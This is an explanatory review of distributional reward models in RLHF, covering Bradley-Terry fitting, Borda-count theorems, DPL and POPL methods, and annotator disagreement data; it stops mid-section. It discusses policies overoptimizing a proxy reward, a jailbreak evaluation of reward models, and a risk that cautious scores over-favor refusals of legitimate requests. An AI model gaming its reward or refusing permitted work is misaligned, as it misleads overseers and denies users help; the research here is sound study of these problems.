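# Distributional reward models and risk-averse optimization in language model alignment

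## Reward models, overoptimization and ways to measure risk

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on judgments from people or other AI systems about which of two responses is better. They then use its scores to train the language model, which is called the policy in this setting. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

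Most reward models output a single number per response. A distributional reward model outputs a spread of possible scores, such as a mean and variance or a set of quantiles. Risk-averse optimization uses this spread to penalize responses whose scores are disputed or uncertain, because an average can hide both problems. A joke that most readers love and a few find hateful may have the same average score as one that everybody finds mildly funny. A high score for a kind of response that was missing from the training data may be little better than a guess. The main experiments with these methods on language models date from 2023 to 2026. They build on a standard training procedure and a well-documented way it fails.

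### Fitting scores to comparisons

The raw material is a set of pairwise comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

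Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The network that computes r is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer swapped for one that emits a single number. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, it minimizes the average over all comparisons of

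loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the network ranks correctly by two points, 0.69 for a tie, and 2.13 for a pair that it ranks the wrong way round by two points. Training therefore adjusts the network mostly to correct pairs in the wrong order.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over three public datasets in *Rufus-Air*, a published recipe from Amazon for training a language model after pretraining. The preferred responses averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another, and the researchers warn readers not to rank the datasets by such numbers.

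A more serious limitation here is that the score doesn't show the reason for it. Two responses can get equal scores because every annotator found them equally good, because half the annotators strongly preferred each, or because the training data contained nothing like either of them. The formula gives 50% in all three cases. Distributional reward models are meant to distinguish these cases.

### Optimizing against the score

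With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy π to earn high scores, and charge it for moving away from the model it started as, π₀:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. In practice, the training program subtracts β times that log ratio from each response's score, so a larger β penalizes divergence more heavily, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy in many small steps to increase the penalized score.

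*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the objective's exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If two responses are equally likely under the starting model and their rewards differ by one point, the optimal policy favors the higher-scoring one by about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. With a small β, a one-point error in the reward model is therefore enough to determine which response the policy strongly favors.

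Best-of-n achieves a similar result without training. The policy produces n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. The standard formula for its distance from the starting model is KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. (A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit.) Since the distance grows with the logarithm of n, each additional nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

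### When a higher score means a worse answer

Overoptimization is when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Practitioners had often noticed it, but measuring it takes an enormous number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by measuring it without human labelers.

Their experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, which are now outdated, but its design is still the usual one. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, replaced the human annotators, and its score defined the true quality of a response. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized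 a policy against a proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n, and recorded how the gold score changed.

The gold score rose, leveled off and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score followed

d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants to be fitted for each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. They settled on this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and afterwards tested it up to n = 60,000, which makes it a real prediction. Larger proxies reached higher peaks. More comparisons helped too, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies hardly beat chance.

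The KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the training early would have, but did not improve the score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues add that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

Why should true quality fall, when it could simply stop rising? Random error in the proxy cannot explain it. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking high proxy scores then means picking lucky noise as well, and the expected true gain is only a fraction of the apparent one:

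true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, so under this account the gold score would keep rising indefinitely. Gao and colleagues attribute its fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. A method that relies on a spread of scores can therefore prevent overoptimization only if the spread widens on these unfamiliar responses.

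More comparisons would help, but the gains would come slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the best gold score that best-of-n could reach. With the smallest proxy, a linear function of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is somewhat uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted far worse. Over this 500-fold range of M, √(log M) rises by only 40%.

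By 2026, post-training uses both learned reward models and automatic checks, such as running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Chang and colleagues start with checkable rewards and use a learned Bradley-Terry reward model only in the last stage, where it scores open-ended quality that no program can check and the policy has the least time to exploit it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses both kinds of reward in one stage, sending each sample to a checker or a reward model according to its task. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops single-number reward models and has the policy itself grade hard-to-check responses using rubrics.

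### Disagreement and missing knowledge

A reward model's score can be uncertain because people disagree or because the model has too little information. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, uses the traditional terms aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise inherent in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge and decreases with more data. For reward models, plainer names for these are disagreement uncertainty and model uncertainty, respectively.

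Disagreement uncertainty is the spread in annotators' judgments of a response that remains however many judgments are collected. Suppose someone asks for comments on a first short story and gets a blunt response. Half the annotators like the honesty, and the other half find it unkind. With ten annotators, the estimated share who approve has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. With a thousand, the error shrinks to 1.6 points, but the next annotator is still as likely to dislike the response as to like it. Other information might narrow the spread, such as who the annotator was or whether the writer had wanted harsh criticism.

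Suppose that a reward model trained on English conversation has to score a legal letter in Estonian. Lawyers who read Estonian might agree completely about the letter. But the training data contained nothing like it, so several networks that fit those data equally well could give it very different scores. This disagreement between networks reflects model uncertainty. Training them on a few thousand Estonian comparisons would reduce it by ruling out some of the scores that the original data allowed.

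Both kinds are large enough to matter. In studies cited by Coste and colleagues, human annotators typically agree with one another on 60 to 75% of comparisons, though some of the disagreement presumably reflects carelessness rather than a real difference of opinion.

In the experiment of Gao and colleagues, every label favored the response that a single gold model scored higher, so the labels contained no disagreement. The policies still overoptimized. A reward model's own errors are therefore enough to cause overoptimization, and a spread of scores that reflects only how much people disagree offers no obvious way to prevent it. A penalty on disagreement needs a different justification, such as protecting people whose preferences are outweighed in the average.

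### From a spread to a single number

Training a policy requires reducing the distribution of a response's score to a single number to maximize. The choice of how to reduce it matters. For example, response A might always score 0.5, while response B scores 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2.

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average score, weighted by probability | 0.5 | 0.6 |
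| Lower quantile, at 10% | Lowest score s such that the chance of scoring s or less is at least 10% | 0.5 | −1 |
| CVaR, at 10% | Average over the worst 10% of outcomes | 0.5 | −1 |
| Mean minus λ × variance, λ = 0.5 | Average score less a charge for spread | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Worst case | Lowest possible score | 0.5 | −1 |

The mean of B is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so a policy that maximizes the mean chooses B. The average of B's squared score is 1, so its variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty is 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. All four risk-averse measures rank A above B.

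They do so at these settings, but raising the quantile's level from 10% to 25% increases B's value from −1 to 1, because the bad outcome now lies wholly below the cut. B would then rank above A even if its bad outcome were −100. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this problem because it averages all outcomes in the worst fraction. At 25% it gives B a value of −0.6, and it ranks A above B until the fraction reaches 80%.

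The variance rule ranks A above B when λ is above about 0.16, and B above A when λ is below that. It penalizes unexpectedly good scores as heavily as bad ones, and it depends on the units of the scores. If all the scores doubled, the variance would quadruple, and the λ at which A and B tie would fall by half. A value of λ that works for one reward model may therefore be quite wrong for another. Rescaling doesn't change the rankings by quantile, CVaR or worst case.

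The worst-case measure has no parameter to set, but it ignores probability. B would score −1 on this measure even if the bad outcome had one chance in a million. The measure is undefined for a normal distribution, which has no lowest value. Researchers therefore apply it to a finite set of estimates, such as the scores from an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models.

Exponential utility is the remaining measure in common use. It replaces each score r with −exp(−r/τ) before averaging, so that low scores weigh much more than high ones. The positive constant τ sets the tolerance for risk, so a smaller τ means more caution. Hahami and colleagues convert the same average back into units of score, which gives the entropic risk measure.

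What B's distribution describes doesn't affect this arithmetic, but it almost entirely determines the interpretation. If four out of five annotators love B and the fifth finds it harmful, choosing A means siding with a minority that has a serious complaint, and reasonable people could decide the other way. If instead four out of five reward models give B a score of 1 and the fifth gives it −1, more data might show which of them is right, and choosing A in the meantime protects against the possibility that the fifth is.

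### Three questions for every method

The distribution a method uses may be over people, over criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or over reward models that fit the same data equally well. The method's name does not reliably indicate which.

Some methods build a risk-averse measure into the reward during training. Others apply the measure only when choosing among finished responses, which limits the harm from a bad estimate but leaves the policy unchanged.

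A higher score from the reward model being optimized is not evidence of improvement, because overoptimization also raises that score. A separate gold model provides a better measure, but Gao and colleagues warned that results from a synthetic setting might not carry over to real ones, because reward models' scores are substantially correlated. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, longer answers will be counted as an improvement. People can catch this error, but human evaluation is far more expensive and subject to the disagreements already described.

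## Distributional preference learning and hidden context

An annotator's choice between two responses often depends on information that the reward model never receives. Students from poor and rich families can value the same advice about college very differently, but the training record holds only the prompt, the two responses and the choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They analyze how it affects a standard reward model and propose a distributional reward model to detect it.

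They write the utility of a response a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context and varies from one comparison to the next. The annotator picks a over b if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), and picks at random in a tie. The reward model has access only to the share of comparisons that a wins, averaged over z:

p(a, b) = P(u(a, z) > u(b, z)) + ½ · P(u(a, z) = u(b, z))

The variable z can stand for the annotator's identity, or for the criterion in the labeling instructions, such as helpfulness in one batch of data and harmlessness in another. It can also stand for a fact available to the annotator but not to the model, such as the date. It can even stand for a momentary error of judgment, so ordinary noise counts as hidden context. This makes the theory very general, but it also means that a sign of hidden context does not necessarily mean people hold different values.

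### The Borda count theorem

The paper's leading example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. The company asks its users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose that this information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and costs everyone else one point, because it clutters the answer. Leaving it out is worth 0 to everybody. The average value of including it is

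0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2

but four comparisons out of five go against it.

A Bradley-Terry model fits these comparisons exactly if it scores the answer with the grant information 1.39 points below the answer without it, since σ(−1.39) = 0.2. If the starting model assigns the two answers equal probability, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 produces the answer without the information 4 times as often as the answer with it. At β = 0.1, the ratio is about a million to 1, so the students who most need to hear about the grant almost never do.

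For any number of responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores put them in the order of their Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda introduced in the 18th century. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats a response picked at random from the comparison set. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, its derivative with respect to every score is zero, which requires that for each response a

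average over b of p(a, b) = average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b))

The left side is the Borda count of a, and the right side increases with r(a), so one response has a higher Borda count than another exactly when it has a higher score. The identity is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

Borda counts record how often a response wins but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues state this precisely with a second formula, in which the Borda count is the response's percentile among all responses in each hidden context, averaged over those contexts. A student who can afford college only with the grant can place the answer about the grant no higher than the 100th percentile, and a student who only slightly prefers that answer to the rest can place it just as high.

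It would be natural to blame the majority for the result in the college example. But the learned ranking can go wrong even when most annotators prefer the response with the higher average utility in every single pair. The paper proves this with three responses:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 in 90% of contexts, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
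| c | Always 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

Response a beats each of the others 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time, so the majority agrees with the averages in every comparison. The reward model still ranks b first because b beats c more often than a does. If c were missing from the data, a would rank first.

The ranking therefore depends on which other responses the developers happened to sample, and collecting more comparisons does not remove the dependence. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, measured how often this matters, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They used a choice model to estimate how much each political group valued each answer option, then computed Borda counts under different sampling rates for the options. In 306 questions (20%), some change in the sampling rates altered the ranking,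 and in 136 it altered the winner. Because the data are survey answers and the values are estimates, the 20% does not carry over directly to chatbots, but the mechanism does. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of near-duplicates in the comparison set can change the scores of all the other responses.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. In a real network, all the scores depend on the same parameters, and even weaker guarantees can fail. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a linear output on fixed features can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise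 majorities a response wins, regardless of their size.

### Why comparisons cannot recover the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry ranking matches average utility when hidden context adds an independent random error to each response's utility, provided the errors have the same distribution for all responses and that distribution has no unusual shape. Ordinary carelessness may roughly meet these conditions. The ranking can differ from average utility when some responses, such as the grant information, vary much more in utility than their rivals.

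No way of fitting scores to comparisons can always identify the response with the higher average value. Two responses are enough to prove this. Suppose response a is worth 0 to every annotator. In one world, response b is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half, so its average is +1. In another world, b is worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Each response wins exactly half the comparisons in both worlds, so any algorithm that receives only the comparisons must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. This example assumes that annotators always pick the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to any continuous model of noisy choice, including Bradley-Terry.

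As a target, average utility gives proper weight to the few students who gain a great deal, but it also gives weight to anyone with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme group could be dangerous. The Borda rule dampens such preferences and tends to favor broadly acceptable answers, though it sometimes favors bland ones. Annotators can also manipulate it. An annotator who slightly prefers one good answer to another can lower the other's score by marking it as worse than answers that are plainly bad.

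### Learning a distribution of utilities

Distributional preference learning (DPL) trains a reward model to output a probability distribution over a response's utility. The distribution is meant to show how utility varies with the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend it to represent disagreement uncertainty, not model uncertainty.

Their mean-and-variance version outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation s(a) for each response, and treats the utility as normally distributed. If the utilities of a and b are independent, their difference is normal too, and the probability that an annotator prefers a is

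P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the annotator's actual choice.

Suppose *a*'s mean is one point higher than *b*'s. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts a 92% chance that the annotator prefers *a*. The loss is 0.08 if the annotator does and 2.54 if they prefer *b*. Raising *a*'s standard deviation to 2 lowers the predicted chance to 69%, which increases the first loss to 0.38 and reduces the second to 1.16. Training therefore raises the standard deviation when labels contradict each other and lowers it when they are consistent.

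The network could also fit contradictory labels by moving the two means together. Comparisons with other responses help to distinguish close means from a large variance. Take a response with mean 0 and two opponents with means of −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the response's own standard deviation is also 0.5, it should almost always beat the weak opponent and almost always lose to the strong one. If it is 3, the response should beat the weak opponent 74% of the time and the strong one 26% of the time. A competent answer to a harmful request follows the second pattern, because it beats most answers when the annotator is judging helpfulness and loses even to poor ones when the annotator is judging harmlessness.

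The categorical version replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for ten evenly spaced utilities, u₁ to u₁₀, running from 0 to 1. Its loss for a comparison that a wins is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) · p(uⱼ | b) · w(i, j)

where w(i, j) is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum is the chance that a random draw from a's distribution beats one from b's. This version can represent a response that people either love or hate, with a peak at each end and little between them, which a normal distribution cannot.

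Both versions leave the units of utility partly arbitrary. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves the normal version's predictions unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) analyzes this scale ambiguity. The categorical loss depends only on the order of the ten values, so their even spacing is a convention. A different spacing would fit the comparisons equally well but could change which of two responses has the higher mean, though not which has the higher quantile.

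To summarize how much hidden context a dataset contains, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r², a standard measure from regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses)

If the responses' mean utilities have a variance of 3 and the average variance within a response is 1, r² is 0.75. Under the model, hidden context accounts for the remaining quarter of the variation. An r² of 1 would mean that the prompt and response completely determine the utility.

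The researchers first tried the method on artificial data with a known correct answer. The alternatives were numbers a between 0 and 1, and the hidden context z was 0 or 1 with equal probability. Below 0.8, the utility was a. From 0.8 upward, it was 2a if z was 1 and zero if z was 0. The average utility is therefore a everywhere, so the best alternative on average is a = 1. But the Borda count climbs to 0.9 just below the threshold and drops to 0.45 at it. The standard reward model reproduced this drop, as the theorem predicts. The DPL models gave wide distributions above 0.8 and narrow ones below, correctly identifying where the hidden context affected utility.

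### The jailbreak study

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of conversations, each with two alternative replies. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest reply in about half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the rest. The criterion is hidden context because a reward model trained on all the comparisons does not receive it as input.

At first, the reward models could infer the labeling criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behavior and most in the helpfulness half were ordinary requests. To hide the criterion better, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotator, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, which is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers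 and its annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore deliberately strengthened the conflict that the experiment tests, and both the human and GPT-3.5 labels were noisy.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, into standard and distributional reward models. To stabilize training of the categorical version, they added a small bonus for spread-out distributions, so some of the spread in its predictions may come from the bonus rather than the labels.

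The researchers tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. Many jailbreaks work by making the goal of helpfulness conflict with that of harmlessness. The researchers took every jailbreak prompt from an existing collection of ChatGPT and Claude responses to which one chatbot had responded safely and the other had not, which gave them 187 pairs of responses. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model picked the response that annotators had chosen in HH-RLHF's helpfulness test set.

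| Reward model | Criterion in the training labels | Score used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
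| Categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | Both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For a normal distribution, the 0.01 quantile equals μ − 2.33s, so a response whose mean is one point higher than another's still ranks lower if its standard deviation is more than 0.43 points higher. This rule is very cautious, since any group larger than 1% could in principle veto a response. In one example from the paper, the mean-and-variance model gave a harmful response a higher mean and a higher variance than a polite refusal, and ranking by the 0.01 quantile put the refusal first.

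As the theory predicts, mixing the two criteria lowered r² in both versions. The mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combined data. The categorical version had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. But a developer who got an r² of 0.53 on a new dataset could not tell from that number alone whether the dataset mixed two criteria, because 0.53 was the result for the combined data in one version and for the harmlessness data in the other.

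The categorical quantile probably does reduce the jailbreak rate for prompts like these, though the reduction is less certain than the table suggests. The rate fell from 25.1% to 13.4%, or from 47 to 25 of the 187 pairs, and sampling error alone gives 95% intervals of roughly 19% to 32% and 9% to 19%. Because both models scored the same pairs, a sharper test uses only the pairs on which they disagree. There are at most 72 of these, and even in that worst case, chance would produce a split as uneven as 47 to 25 only about once in a hundred tries.

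This isn't true of the mean-and-variance quantile, which failed on 38 pairs. The difference of nine from the standard model's 47 failures would be convincing if all 38 were among those 47, but it could easily be luck if the two models failed on entirely different pairs. This calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, for which the paper gives no figures.

Before the researchers applied the quantile, both distributional models did worse than the standard one, with 57 and 60 failures to its 47. These differences could also be chance, but they count against the idea that learning a distribution protects by itself. An increase is plausible because a standard model can account for a harmful answer's losses only by lowering its score, while a distributional model can widen the spread and leave the mean high. Training a policy on the mean of such a model might then make the policy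 easier to jailbreak.

The protection also came with slightly lower helpfulness accuracy, about two points below the standard model's 68.2% for both quantile scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that risk aversion did not harm the categorical model, since its accuracy was 66.2% with either score, but switching to the categorical model had already lowered accuracy by two points. The accuracy test may also miss the most likely side effect. Refusals tend to be uncontroversial, so a cautious score could favor them even when a legitimate request only looks suspicious. Testing this would require pairs in which the refusal is the worse response.

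### The independence assumption

Both DPL losses treat the utilities of the two responses as independent draws, although one annotator, with one set of values, judges both. The researchers' own definition of hidden context applies the same z to both responses in a comparison.

The mismatch matters most when two responses are controversial for the same reason. Suppose half of all annotators love a kind of satire and half hate it, and they compare two nearly identical pieces of it, one of which has a spelling mistake. Everyone may prefer the piece without the mistake. But if both pieces have a standard deviation of 2 and the correctly spelled one's mean is only 0.2 higher, the mean-and-variance formula gives it a 53% chance of winning. To fit unanimous labels, the network has to shrink the spreads or increase the difference in means, even though annotators still disagree just as much about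 the satire.

The synthetic test probably could not reveal this weakness. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) reused the test in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, but changed the original code to keep the annotator's identity the same within each comparison. This suggests the original code drew z separately for the two alternatives, as the loss assumes.

An even more basic problem is that some hidden contexts leave no trace in comparisons at all. If one annotator values every response 5 points more than another annotator does, both make the same choices. That might seem harmless, but it can reverse a risk-averse ranking. The college example shows how:

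| | Low-income students (20%) | Other students (80%) | Average | 0.01 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zero point: the answer without grant information* | | | | |
| With information | 10 | −1 | 1.2 | −1 |
| Without information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Zero point: the answer with grant information* | | | | |
| With information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without information | −10 | 1 | −1.2 | −10 |

The lower half of the table subtracts 10 from low-income students' utilities, both with and without the information, and adds 1 to everyone else's. This doesn't change any student's preference or its strength. Average utility is 1.2 points higher with the information in both halves. The quantile is higher without the information in the upper half, because the information mildly annoys most students, but higher with it in the lower half, because leaving it out badly hurts a few. The comparisons can't show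 which zero point is right, so a risk-averse rule protects the low-income students only if the model happens to place their losses on the appropriate side of zero.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for normally distributed utilities. With three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce exactly the same pairwise choices, even with the zero point and scale fixed. In the simplest case, all the means are equal, and each response wins half of its comparisons whatever the correlations. Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses solves this part of the problem, because it shows which responses tend to win with the same people. It cannot reveal a shift that affects all responses equally, since such a shift never changes which one an annotator picks.

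Shirali and colleagues reach a related conclusion without assuming normal distributions. They prove that no estimator from a broad class, which covers most practical learning methods, can reliably recover the variance of the difference between two responses' utilities from anonymous comparisons. DPL estimates spread by assuming particular distributions and independence, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on those assumptions. The drop in r² on the combined data shows that the spread responds to conflicting criteria, but not that it is the right size for any given response, and a 0.01 quantile depends heavily on that size.

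Shirali and colleagues propose fixing this by recording which comparisons came from the same person. Pairs of choices by one annotator show whether people who like one response also like another, which is enough to estimate the missing variance. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) instead includes a correlation in the loss of its mean-and-variance model, and estimates the correlation from the share of annotators who call a pair a tie.

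### Sets of reward functions and trained policies

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL) avoids the independence assumption by learning many complete reward functions instead of one distribution per response. Each function is meant to represent a consistent point of view. A reward function is Pareto-optimal here if no alternative does at least as well on every comparison and better on some.

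To find such functions, the method starts with a random population of candidates. It shuffles the training comparisons and goes through them one at a time, keeping only the candidates that rank each one correctly. If no remaining candidate does, it skips that comparison, which probably contradicts an earlier one. The last remaining candidate goes into the next generation. The method repeats this selection many times with new random orders, then adds small random changes to the selected functions and begins again. When comparisons conflict, the method keeps candidates that fit whichever comes first in the random order, so functions for both sides can survive.

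For language models, the researchers applied this procedure to the last layer of the standard reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues had trained, and sampled 100 functions from the final population. Averaging the functions' scores gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6% and a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. Using the 10th percentile of the scores instead lowered the jailbreak rate to 15.0% and the accuracy to 65.7%.

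If these rates refer to the same 187 pairs, they correspond to 33 and 28 failures, against 25 for the categorical DPL quantile. A difference of three pairs cannot establish which method is better, and the two used different quantiles. The source of the improvement is more informative. DPL beat the standard model only after switching to the quantile, while most of POPL's gain appeared with the plain average, and its quantile prevented only five more failures. The spread of POPL's scores may not measure disagreement alone, because it could also include model uncertainty about the last layer.

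Keeping whole reward functions should matter more when a system takes several steps. Suppose that each of two steps pleases half the users and displeases the other half. The same half could be displeased both times, or each user could be displeased once, which spreads the dissatisfaction evenly. DPL gives the same distributions in both cases because it doesn't record which users each score came from. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a problem when the reward model scores one complete response.

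Both jailbreak experiments used reward models to rank responses that chatbots had already written, and neither trained a policy. The results therefore don't show whether a policy trained on the quantile would overoptimize. A spread that reflects only disagreement is not designed to prevent overoptimization.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) did train policies on DPL reward models, but in simulated navigation and robot tasks. Users differed in where they wanted the agent to go or put objects. In a maze task, the DPL policy converged on a wrong goal, and in a robot-arm task it chose at random between the users' preferred locations. Their own method, which infers a user's preferences from a few earlier choices, did much better.

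They found the same pattern in reward models for language. Their dataset simulated two users, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, and included only comparisons on which the two disagreed. A DPL model based on Llama-2-7B predicted 49.5% of choices correctly, while their method predicted 76.4%. DPL could hardly have done better, because when two equally common users always disagree, a model that doesn't know which one is choosing can only guess. A developer can use a distribution to detect that users want different things, but needs information about each user to give them a suitable answer.

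*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) reports the closest experiment with a language model policy. The experiment used a different kind of distributional reward model, and it used the same reward model to train and evaluate the risk-averse policy.

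## Predicting when annotators will disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues partly created the conflict in their jailbreak study by having GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the opposite criterion. Ordinary preference data also contain plenty of disagreement, but developers rarely see it because most datasets record only the majority's choice for each pair. *Diverging Preferences* examines two datasets for which the individual votes are available.

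MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair and could call it a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a one-point difference between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. They also restored the pairs that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out because annotators disagreed too much about them.

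A pair is diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant. Diverging pairs make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

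| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
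| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other had 53, and the annotators disagreed about which was better. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not carelessness. The table supports this conclusion, but its percentages are rough because the samples were small and three of the researchers who labeled the same pairs agreed only moderately on the causes (Cohen's κ of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement). The errors in the last row are an exception, since more careful checking would remove a disagreement caused by one annotator missing a false statement.

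### Telling a split vote from a tie

Even a perfect Bradley-Terry model could not distinguish pairs that split annotators evenly from pairs that all annotators consider tied, because both would have a score difference of zero. Real models do worse because they often strongly favor one response in a split pair.

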